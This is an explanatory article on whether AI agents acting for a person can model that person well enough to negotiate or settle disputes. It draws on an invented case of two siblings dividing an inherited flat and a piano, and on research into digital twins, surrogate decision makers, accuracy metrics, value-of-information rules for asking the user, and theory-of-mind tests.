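# Can an AI agent know a person well enough to settle disagreements for them?

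## What it means for an AI agent to stand in for someone in a disagreement

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as sending an email or paying for something, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Some agents act for one person in dealings with others, for example by bargaining over a price, arguing a position in a group discussion, or ranking proposals. The person an agent acts for is called its principal. Since the principal is usually absent, the agent has to rely on a model of that person, which consists of stored facts and whatever the language model infers from them.

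In an invented case, Ana and Ben, sister and brother, inherit their mother's flat in equal shares and disagree on four points. Ana wants to sell the flat, while Ben would rather rent it out for a few years. If they sell, Ana would accept €290,000, but Ben wants at least €320,000. Ana has a loan to repay and wants the sale finished by the end of March, but Ben wants to wait until September. Both also want their mother's piano. Ana learned to play on it. Ben doesn't play, but his daughter has just started lessons. Three years ago, Ana complained in an email to a friend that the piano was a monster nobody would want in their living room. She no longer feels that way but has never written that down.

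After two bad phone calls, the siblings consider letting their AI agents settle the disagreement. Each sibling has an agent with access to their email, calendar and documents.

### Mediator, representative, simulation

"Leaving it to the AI" could mean several different arrangements. In one, a single system acts as a mediator between both siblings. Ana and Ben each write down what they want, and the system drafts a settlement that they both read, criticize and send back. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which drafts consensus statements for groups. Ana and Ben speak for themselves throughout, so if the mediator misreads Ana, she sees the mistake in the next draft and rejects it. But this takes up her time. In *HABERMOLT*, an account of a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out that people in a mediated discussion must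 still read, write and come back as it develops.

A representative takes one side. Ana's agent argues for her and Ben's argues for him, and the agents exchange messages without the siblings taking part. Ana may see nothing until the agents reach a deal.

The remaining arrangement is a simulation in which neither party takes part. Suppose the family's solicitor wants to know how the quarrel will end, so he or she gives a language model a description of each sibling and has it play out the argument twenty times. This gives the solicitor a forecast, and the siblings need never hear of it. Such simulations have respectable uses. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) suggest using them to refine a decision procedure before real people have to live with it.

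People confuse the last two because the software can be identical. The simulated Ana in the solicitor's test might produce, word for word, the email that Ana's representative sends. But a mistake that would only make the solicitor's forecast wrong would give away a piano if the representative made it. A study showing that simulated people resemble real people on average may therefore be all the solicitor needs, but it gives Ana very little evidence about whether her own agent will represent her accurately.

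Representatives also differ in how much they can do without approval. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game where players trade chips. With an advisor or a coach, the player still reviews the suggestions and drafts the offers. A delegate makes the move itself, and the player can read its reasons but cannot veto or change the move. The other players could not tell whether an offer came from a person or the AI. An agent that prepares an offer and waits for Ana's yes has much less authority than a delegate, even if both would write the same offer.

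### How a representative works

The agent starts with a profile, the information stored about the principal. Ana's might include the transcript of a half-hour interview, her answers to a questionnaire about money and family, and several years of email. On the platform that Low and colleagues run, the agent interviews its user, chooses what to record in a text file, and uses that file in every later discussion.

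Next, the software puts the profile, or the parts that look relevant, in the language model's input, along with an instruction in ordinary words, such as "Negotiate for Ana, try to get a sale by March, and don't go below €290,000." Given a sequence of words or word-pieces w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats. The profile and instruction affect the output because they are part of the sequence that these probabilities depend on. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this produces a character. If the input opens with a description of someone taking part in a conversation, the most plausible continuation is the sort of thing a person of that description would say, so a model given a description of Ana continues as somebody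 like Ana.

Ben's agent then sends a message, the software adds it to the model's input, and the model generates a reply. This repeats until both sides accept the same terms or one of them gives up. If the agent has the authority, it then sends the email confirming the deal.

The description of Ana at the top of the prompt has to be short, and Shanahan and colleagues observe that the conversation extends it and can overwrite it. In a negotiation, half of that conversation comes from the other side. Every message from Ben's agent becomes part of the text that determines what Ana's agent says next, so a long, sympathetic account of Ben's daughter and her piano lessons may sway Ana's agent in a way that it would not have swayed Ana.

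The other consequence is that the model doesn't have to settle on one version of Ana. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had not fixed on one at the start. Many versions of Ana likewise fit her profile, including some who would trade the piano for an earlier date and some who would never forgive anyone for suggesting it. Two runs of the same negotiation could produce one of each. Shanahan and colleagues mention that the system could write its object down in hidden notes at the start of the game. The equivalent for Ana is to state her position on the piano in her profile.

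Their 2023 account concerns models that have only learned to predict text, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the account still largely holds after that training, because the helpful assistant is one of the characters the model can play, which the training refines and makes the main one. They are unsure how complete this explanation is.

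Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues note in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that stating preferences is not enough if the agent misunderstands or ignores them, so the user also needs a way to check what the agent understood. For example, Ana's old email about the monster in the living room is genuine and in her own words, but an agent that relies on it will misrepresent her.

### Guessing what the profile leaves out

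No profile covers everything that comes up in an argument, so the agent has to fill gaps. Doing that well takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends, and to predict their behaviour from it. Say Ben keeps asking for more time but never mentions the rent. Ana's agent might infer that he doesn't care about the income and isn't ready to give up the flat, and predict that a last family Christmas there would do more to persuade him than another €5,000. The agent also needs this skill to work out what Ana, its own principal, would want when Ben's side raises something she never discussed.

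Language models clearly have something of the kind for fictional people. Marks and colleagues show a model continuing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To do that, it has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. But David is fictional, so any believable version of him will do, whereas an agent standing in for Ben can be wrong about him because Ben is a real person.

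Persona simulation means prompting or training a language model to answer as a given kind of person would, or as one real person would. If the solicitor asks a model to reply as "a woman in her forties who has inherited half a flat", the model is simulating a type of person. A simulation of one real, identified person is usually called a digital twin. A model that answers new questions about the flat as Ana, based on her interview and emails, is her digital twin. *Who are you?* (2026) makes the same distinction between simulating sub-populations and impersonating specific individuals, and notes that engineers used "digital twin" for models of physical products long before anyone applied it to people.

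*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) acknowledges that every digital twin loses something, since no set of inputs fully captures a person, and requires only that the twin be close enough to be useful. Part of that standard is that the twin's behaviour could have come from a similar person. This seems reasonable for market research, but it's a poor standard for a representative, because a woman very similar to Ana might happily let the piano go.

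When the profile doesn't cover a question and inference fails, the agent falls back on the model prior, the answer a language model tends to give when it has no information about the person. Asked who should have a dead mother's piano, a model may well favour whichever child plays, which happens to suit Ana. If Ben's agent gives that answer too, Ben loses the piano because of a default that isn't based on anything about him, and his agent's message will read just as fluently as if it had come from his profile.

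The prior is hard to spot from test scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict individual people's answers to personality questionnaires, using text those people had written among other inputs. In many set-ups the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default, and the paper warns that a low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured any particular person. If most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a program that answers 3.5 for everybody will usually be close without having learned anything about any of them. The most convincing exception in the study was GPT-4, a model from 2023, so newer models may do better.

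### From voting software to personal agents

The idea of software that stands in for a person in collective decisions is older than the current language models. In January 2018 César Hidalgo, who builds public-data platforms, proposed augmented democracy. In *Augmented Democracy*, he describes giving each citizen a digital twin that would predict their vote on a bill from questionnaires, reading habits, purchases, and the citizen's corrections of its mistakes. He argued that people often lack the time to take part in decisions even when they have the means. Madrid, for example, let residents vote on tens of millions of euros of city spending, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding experiments, and he admitted that the technology was not ready, noting that the two voice assistants in his own home were unreliable.

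*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) revived the idea using language models and took it further. Every citizen would have an agent that reads each legislative proposal and votes on it. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer.

An agent that votes only has to choose yes or no, but agents settling the siblings' quarrel over a flat have to make offers, give reasons, and answer points nobody foresaw. Language models gave agents this ability. Jarrett and colleagues then moved from having models play characters to having them represent people, by training them to write the opinions and objections of individual participants in a consensus-finding exercise.

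The last thing such an agent needed was access to the principal's accounts, which a consumer product now offers. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the company says that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and "negotiate on their behalf". Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, also lists negotiating among its jobs, along with booking and buying. A month before the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", which is a very large claim about how well it can model a person.

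OpenAI introduced its equivalent, Dots, later in September for people paying at least $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on December 2 the company opened Dots to $20 subscribers and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers can approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so users can copy them in on conversations.

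OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives mostly modest examples. A Dot notices that a television has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts, which involves what several people want. OpenAI also says that Dots learn what matters to their users and look for ways to help before anyone asks. The stakes are much higher with an inherited flat than with a television refund, but the agent would rely on much the same profile, instructions, messages and account access.

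### Accuracy, and whether it would be enough

Lavi sorts worries about AI delegates into those that come from unreliable technology and those that would remain even if the technology worked, and Ana and Ben face both kinds.

Jarrett and colleagues judge how well an agent represents someone by where the whole process ends up. The agent is a good representative if, on average, the outcome is worth the same to everyone as it would have been had the person taken part themselves. They also consider a perfect clone, which in every situation would choose each possible reply with the same probability as the person, but find this incomplete as a test. It is too strict about details that don't matter, such as Ana's spelling, and too lenient about small differences that compound over an exchange. Suppose Ben's agent opens at €350,000 and lowers its price by one per cent a round where Ben would have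 held firm. After ten rounds it stands at about €316,500, which is below the least he would accept, even though no single message looked like a blunder.

By Jarrett and colleagues' definition, an agent only has to produce the same outcomes the person would have. But they intend their agents for scenario studies and the design of decision procedures, where nobody has to live with the result. Low and colleagues, whose agents speak for actual users, also require that the person can inspect and correct what the agent said in their name. If Ana's agent correctly predicts that she would give up the piano in return for a sale by March, and agrees to it, she gets the deal she would have made. However accurate the agent is, she can still object that the decision was hers to make, or that she might have felt differently after talking to her brother.

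## Deciding what the agent must get right, and how often

Suppose Ben's agent tells Ana's agent that Ben will agree to sell the flat by the end of March if his daughter gets the piano. Judging whether Ana's agent handles this offer accurately requires first deciding what it should be accurate about. At least four answers are possible, and each calls for a different reply from Ana's agent.

### Four targets

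The agent could give the answer Ana would give today. She is still upset about her last phone call with Ben, so if asked now whether she would trade the piano for an earlier sale, she would say no.

Or the agent could make the choice she would make with money at stake. Her loan costs her €600 a month, so waiting from March until September would cost €3,600. She might well sign if she had the contract in front of her.

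The agent could also aim for what Ana would think after reflection. Given a week, she may realize that her real objection is to a stranger owning the piano. She would be glad for her niece to have it, as long as the family never sells it.

Or the agent could aim for the outcome Ana would have reached herself. She tends to give way when her brother gets upset. In a real conversation, she might have given up the piano in the first ten minutes and ended up with a sale in June.

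So, depending on what it means to be faithful to Ana, the agent should refuse the swap, accept it, accept it with a condition, or settle for less than Ben's side has already offered.

Today's answer is the easiest target to test, because a researcher can ask for it, but it depends on how the question is worded. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a question about the dollar value of a health risk. In one version, people state the most they would pay for an injection that protects them, and in another, they state how much someone would have to pay them to take on the risk. On a ten-step scale of dollar amounts, answers averaged 3.27 in the first version, a little above the $1,000 step, and 6.82 in the second, just below the $250,000 step. The gap was just as wide when participants answered again in a later wave, so it isn't random noise.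 Ana's agent would face the same problem with the piano. Asking what she would pay Ben to keep it could produce a very different price from asking what Ben would have to pay her to give it up. Since both siblings have a claim to the piano, neither wording is obviously right.

Choices with money at stake are harder to predict. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated about a thousand Americans and compared the simulations' choices in games played for real money with the people's own, as reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information about each person were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group's average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. The same simulations did much better than that kind of guess on survey questions, so Ana can learn little from a good survey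 score about how her agent will handle her money.

The price an agent puts on things can also change with whatever is in its input. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options for a user, then inferred from the choices how much extra the models would pay for each feature. These amounts rose when the models saw examples of expensive past bookings, and fell when they saw cheap ones or were given a student persona. Some of that is sensible personalization, but if most of the purchases in Ana's email date from the year she was saving for a deposit, her agent may sell her share of everything for too little.

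No survey can record Ana's considered view, because she hasn't formed it yet. Asking her the same question two weeks later only shows whether she gives the same answer. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises a related problem about software that would predict patients' wishes. Such software may capture what a healthy person thinks about a future illness but miss what that person will think once ill. The article cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Ana's considered view is a dangerous target to give an agent, though an attractive one in principle, because almost any deal could be defended as what she would have wanted if she had thought about it longer.

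If an agent will commit Ana to something, I think the most relevant of these targets is the choice she would make with the contract in front of her.

### Matching the outcome

Jarrett and colleagues chose the remaining target, the outcome the person would have reached, and defined it formally. Let x be the state of a discussion, meaning everything said so far, and u the next thing somebody says. A person's behaviour is a policy π\*(u | x), the probability of saying u in state x, and the agent's is π̃(u | x). A mechanism τ turns what people say into the next state. For the siblings, the mechanism is an exchange of messages, but it could be a mediator or a voting rule. f(π, τ) is the probability distribution over outcomes ω when everyone follows their policies under the mechanism until the discussion ends. Q(ω) lists what an outcome is worth to each participant.

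Jarrett and colleagues compare three standards of equivalence. The strictest is the clone, which requires π̃(u | x) = π\*(u | x) for every x and u. A looser standard looks at one step at a time and requires that putting in the agent leaves the expected value of what follows unchanged. The loosest, which they adopt, compares only the average worth of the final outcome. They prove that any agent meeting a stricter standard also meets the looser ones, and that the reverse can fail when some features of what people say have no effect on the result. They measure departures from the loosest standard like this:

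Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of 𝓛( E[Q(ω)] under f(π\*, τ), E[Q(ω)] under f(π̃, τ) )

Here E is the average over possible outcomes and 𝓛 is any measure of the gap between two sets of numbers. Despite the name, a higher score means a worse representative. Because of the maximum, the agent's score comes from the mechanism and payoffs it handles worst.

Agents that match a person's average result can expose her to different risks. Suppose Ana, acting for herself, has an even chance of a deal worth 8 to her and a deal worth 4. An agent that always gets a 6 matches her average. So does an agent that gets a 12 half the time and nothing the other half, but she may not want that risk. The formula can detect this risk if Q covers many ways of valuing outcomes, such as one that counts only whether a deal falls below 4, but the experiment used a single payoff model.

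It drew on 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five received a political question, and each person wrote an opinion. A mediator built in the Habermas Machine research then drafted a consensus statement. Each person criticized the draft without seeing what the others had written, and the mediator revised it.

Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on critiques by 1,828 people. They tested the models on 462 other people and on questions that were not in the training data. The agents replaced only the person's critique of the draft. Each agent received the question, the opinion the person had just written about it, the draft, and what the person had written on other questions.

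One participant had written that some wealth tax should be mandatory, but that a severe one would drive rich people and their money away. The larger trained model, standing in for this person, agreed with the draft and added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave. The smaller trained model only praised the draft for capturing the nuances. The larger model without the extra training questioned whether the tax should exist at all, which misrepresents the person's position.

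The researchers had the mediator revise the draft once using the real critiques and once using the agents' critiques, then had another model predict how strongly each participant would agree with the results. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all with trained agents, even when they replaced the whole group, but it fell significantly with untrained agents. In tests with the small model, agents that knew only a participant's demographics wrote much less faithful critiques than agents that had seen the participant's other opinions and critiques.

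This is decent evidence that a model can stand in for someone at one step of a discussion. But the agents' task was easy, since each had the person's own opinion on the question being discussed. Ana's agent has nothing as recent about the piano. No participant judged an agent or a revised statement, and Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative.

A bad representative can pass a test that judges only outcomes, because its input may be ignored. A large language model compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. When the small untrained model replaced one participant, its score was 13% short of the best possible, compared with 30% when it replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. A negotiation between two people has no larger group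 to offset mistakes, so whatever Ana's agent gets wrong directly affects the deal.

I also doubt that most people would want a representative to have this target. An agent that reproduces Ana's outcomes reproduces her habit of giving in to Ben. An accurate forecast has to include that habit, but people who hire a negotiator usually hope to do better than they would alone.

### What an accuracy figure means

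Most published figures concern survey answers, and the same result can look excellent or mediocre depending on how someone reports it. Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations had a raw accuracy of 72.8%, meaning they matched that share of people's answers to a survey of social attitudes. Two weeks later, the same people matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers, which is their test-retest agreement. A program that always picks the most common answer would have matched 59.3%.

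Dividing accuracy by test-retest agreement gives 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. This sounds close to perfect. But the program that ignores the individual gets 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, on the same measure. To see what the simulation gained from knowing the person, subtract the baseline from both figures:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%

The simulation covers about two thirds of the distance between ignoring people and matching them as well as they match themselves.

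| Measure | Most common answer | Simulation | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Divided by retest agreement | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Share of the distance from baseline to retest | 0% | 67% | 100% |

Predictions of a person's answers can be more accurate than the person's retest agreement, though people often treat that agreement as a ceiling. If a man says yes to a question 80% of the time, at random, he agrees with himself on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeat occasions, but anyone who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A 92% ratio of accuracy to retest agreement therefore doesn't mean that only 8% of the possible improvement remains.

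"Accuracy" can also be calculated with partial credit for near misses. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used this method to test digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The tests covered 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, which looks close to 72.8%, but random answers scored 0.629. The language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, so adding people's answers improved the score by only 0.014.

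Correlation across people measures how well the model distinguishes individuals. For a given question, it shows whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the twins' answers give no indication of who answered higher or lower. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins built from demographics alone.

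It is much easier to score well on a similar-sounding measure, the correlation across questions for one person at a time. Nearly everybody agrees more with "I love my children" than with "I enjoy going to the dentist." A model that has learned this pattern will produce answers that correlate with almost anyone's, even if it can't distinguish Ana from Ben.

Group results have the same weakness. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling simulated answers among the people they represent would not change the group average. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with digital twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals departed from them.

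Correlation can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the answers are too high or too low overall. If an agent sets every client's lowest acceptable price €20,000 too low, its correlation with the true prices is still 1, but every client who sells at the agent's price loses €20,000. For an agent that represents people, I would first compare raw accuracy with a baseline, then use correlation to check whether the agent knows anything about the individual.

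### How well relatives do

An agent arguably needs to be only as good as the people who already make decisions for others. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors commonly ask a close relative to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. This is perhaps the best-studied case of one person predicting another's decisions.

The standard figure for how well people predict a patient's treatment choices comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues' systematic review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and a relative or other chosen surrogate separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more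 accurate than the default next of kin.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that ignores the individual against the predictions of relatives acting as surrogates. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. It was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than the rest, so knowing the patient gave them no measurable advantage over the rule there.

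A 2013 study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how a high score can coexist with almost no knowledge of the person. It asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time, because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Five patients didn't, and the surrogates identified one of them. The study also reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

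κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because 97.5% of each group chose the drug, chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement (0.975² + 0.025²), so κ is about 0.18. In another scenario, κ was −0.02, meaning agreement was slightly worse than chance.

Later work has found broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports agreement from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) reports that among African-American dialysis patients, only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care, and the surrogates' confidence had little relation to whether they agreed with the patient.

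The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate after discussing the patient's wishes, although the dementia review includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate. In *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, the main effect of such conversations seems to be that surrogates say "I don't know" less often. A similar effect would be especially bad in an agent with a growing profile, because the agent would check with the person less often without knowing their wishes any better.

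Some of the errors come from the surrogates' own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) concluded that people deciding for a partner mean to respect the partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own preferences aside. A language model's prior could affect an agent's decisions in much the same way.

The 68% for relatives and the 72.8% for simulations aren't directly comparable. Random guessing would get about half of the medical questions right, since most of them had two possible answers, but it scored only 35% on the attitude survey. More importantly, relatives decide because nobody can ask the patient. (Whether accuracy is the main reason to trust relatives is a separate ethical question.) Ana has her phone with her at work, so her agent can ask her and has less excuse for guessing.

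### How errors add up

The siblings disagree on four points: whether to sell, the price, the date and the piano. Suppose an agent is right about Ana's position on each point with probability 0.728, and that a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. It would then get all four right with probability 0.728⁴, or 28%. Ana herself, at the average retest rate, would repeat all four of her answers with probability 0.795⁴, or 40%. An agent that always gave the most common answer would get all four right 12% of the time.

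These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume the agent's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. If the agent misjudges how badly Ana needs the money, it will probably get the price, the date and the decision to sell wrong together. When mistakes cluster like this, more deals are entirely right and more are wrong in several places at once. If the agent always got either everything right or everything wrong, the chance of a fully correct deal would rise to 72.8%.

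Other effects push the figure down. The 72.8% is an average over questions of varying difficulty. If the agent is right 95% of the time on two points but only about 50% of the time on the other two, the chance of getting all four right falls to about 23%. Negotiations also proceed in steps, so a wrong answer about the date can lead to an offer that Ana would otherwise never have had to consider. And people seldom need an agent to settle questions that nearly everybody answers the same way, but those questions raise the average accuracy.

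### When the agent should ask

If the agent can reach its principal, the useful question is whether a guess is good enough to save the trouble of asking. Let p be the chance that the agent is right in this case, L the loss if it's wrong, and c the cost of asking. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, while asking costs c. So the agent should act without asking when

(1 − p) × L < c

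In a smaller dispute than the flat, a landlord offers a departing tenant part of her deposit, and her agent believes she would accept. If the agent accepts and is wrong, she loses $500 (L). Asking her first costs $20 in time and annoyance (c). If the probability p that the agent is right is 0.90, the expected loss from accepting is 0.10 × $500 = $50, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.97, the expected loss is 0.03 × $500 = $15, so it should accept. The break-even point is p = 1 − c/L = 0.96.

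If asking still costs $20, an agent that is right 72.8% of the time should act without asking only when less than about $74 is at stake. A misjudged price for the flat could easily cost Ana €5,000, so a €20 interruption is worth it unless the agent is more than 99.6% sure, and people don't give the same answer that reliably when asked the same question twice.

The idea is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It compared the expected value of opening the calendar, asking first, and doing nothing, which gave it two probability thresholds. It left the user alone below the lower threshold, acted above the upper one, and asked in between. Both thresholds depended on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar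 window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program then required a higher probability before opening one.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents with many possible actions. The agent works out how good its best action is now, and how good its best action would be after each answer the user might give. The average improvement is the value of the question, and the agent asks the question if this value outweighs the burden of asking. So a question has no value if no answer to it would change what the agent does, however unsure the agent is. With two options and a reliable answer, the value is (1 − p) × L.

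Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared this approach with weighing the stakes, using a guessing task that mixed identifying animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10. When the penalty for each question was small, weighing the stakes earned 14.14 points and the best fixed threshold earned 11.49. Disagreements also differ in their stakes, so one threshold can't suit both a television refund and a dead mother's piano.

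The simple rule assumes that the person's answer is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a version in which the answer is sometimes wrong, perhaps because the person is distracted or misreads the question. If the answer is wrong with probability e, asking costs c + e × L. With e = 0.02 in the deposit case, asking costs $30, and the break-even point drops from 0.96 to 0.94.

Whether the principal can undo a mistake also matters. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that asking beforehand often brought no benefit when users could easily correct the agent afterwards. An agent tidying a calendar can therefore often act without asking. In a negotiation, the other side has usually relied on the agreement by the time the principal sees it, so L stays high unless the deal waits for approval. The paper also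 found that ordinary reasoning agents, which had no such rule, generally asked fewer questions when they were set to think for longer. Letting the model decide when to ask is therefore risky, and a stronger reasoner may be no more likely to check.

L may be the hardest quantity to supply, because Ana's agent has to estimate it from the same profile it uses to guess her wishes. If the agent believes the old email about the monster in the living room, it will be too confident that she would give up the piano and will also think that a mistake hardly matters. Both errors make it more likely to act without asking. Ana can prevent this by setting L herself for the things she cares about.

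### Estimating p for the case in hand

The p in the rule is the agent's chance of being right about the decision at hand, not its average accuracy. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions like the one about the deposit. On 90 of them it is certain to be right, and on the other 10 it is right 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 97%, so an owner who uses 0.97 as p will let it act every time, at an expected cost of 3 × $500 = $1,500. If the agent can recognize the 10 hard cases and ask about only those, the cost is 10 × $20 = $200.

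For this to work, the agent's confidence has to be calibrated, so that when it reports 90%, it is right about nine times in ten. Language models aren't reliably calibrated by default. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the confidence they state in words is often too high, and that confidence scores can become unreliable when the questions move to a new domain. So an agent calibrated on Ana's opinions about politics may be badly calibrated on her feelings about her mother's furniture.

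The same paper distinguishes two error rates that are easy to mix up. If an agent handles 100 questions, asks the person about 50 and gets 5 of the rest wrong, it has made an unauthorized mistake on 5% of all questions, but on 10% of those it answered by itself. The rule requires the second rate, calculated separately for each level of the agent's confidence.

Ana could check her agent by answering some questions about money and family, keeping the answers out of its profile, and comparing them with its predictions and stated confidence. That would expose gross overconfidence, but she would need many questions to tell whether the agent is above or below the 0.96 line. On thirty independent questions, an agent that is right 90% of the time still has nearly a one-in-five chance of making at most one mistake, and so scoring about 97% or higher.

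## Judging whether a language model can follow another person's point of view

Recent language models score close to perfect on the classic theory-of-mind tests, but those tests are much easier than representing someone in a family dispute. Ana might still rely on published scores, because checking an agent against her own answers takes many questions, and a model that understands people in general might seem a safe choice to represent her.

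### Two stories

In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the question is where she will look first.

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sally puts it in the basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves it | Box | Basket |
| Sally returns | Box | Basket |

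The correct answer is the basket. To reach it, the reader has to track the marble's location separately from Sally's belief about it, change her belief only when she could have learned what happened, and use that belief to predict what she will do next. The test works only if Sally is wrong, because otherwise anyone who named the marble's actual location would pass. Children usually start to pass at about age four.

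Harder stories involve one person's belief about what another person believes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on a story in which Hannah arrives late for lunch and asks for the free chair next to Ama. Ama says she is saving it for Abi. Hannah knows that Abi went home sick that morning, so she sits with Carolyn instead. Carolyn then tells her that Ama was in a rehearsal all morning and probably hadn't heard that Abi had gone home.

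One question is whether Hannah could truthfully say, "I thought Ama knew that Abi had gone home sick." Abi has gone home, but Ama believes Abi is still coming. Until Hannah spoke to Carolyn, she thought Ama knew, which would have made the excuse about the chair look like a lie. So Hannah could truthfully say it, even though what she thought was false. One model answered no on the grounds that Ama didn't know, but the question was about what Hannah had thought.

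Quarrels often involve a mistake about what the other person knows. If Ben assumes Ana knows about his daughter's piano lessons and she doesn't, he will think she is claiming the piano out of spite. Her agent has to recognize his mistake before it can answer him sensibly.

### From early high scores to altered stories

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have one. By 2023, Michal Kosinski and others were reporting impressive scores for language models on tests designed for people. Critics suspected contamination, meaning that the models' training text had included the test stories or close copies of them.

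The same year, the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered small details of the stories. In one version, a bag is transparent, so the character can see what is in it whatever the label says. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed an original false-belief story but didn't account for how the alteration changed the character's belief. The overview also cites later work that traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical world. On that account, the model can represent a belief but doesn't infer that people can see through a transparent bag.

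Other researchers wrote tests that are harder to pass from memory. *FANToM* (2023) uses conversations in which some characters lack information that others have. A model gets credit only if it answers every question of a given type correctly.

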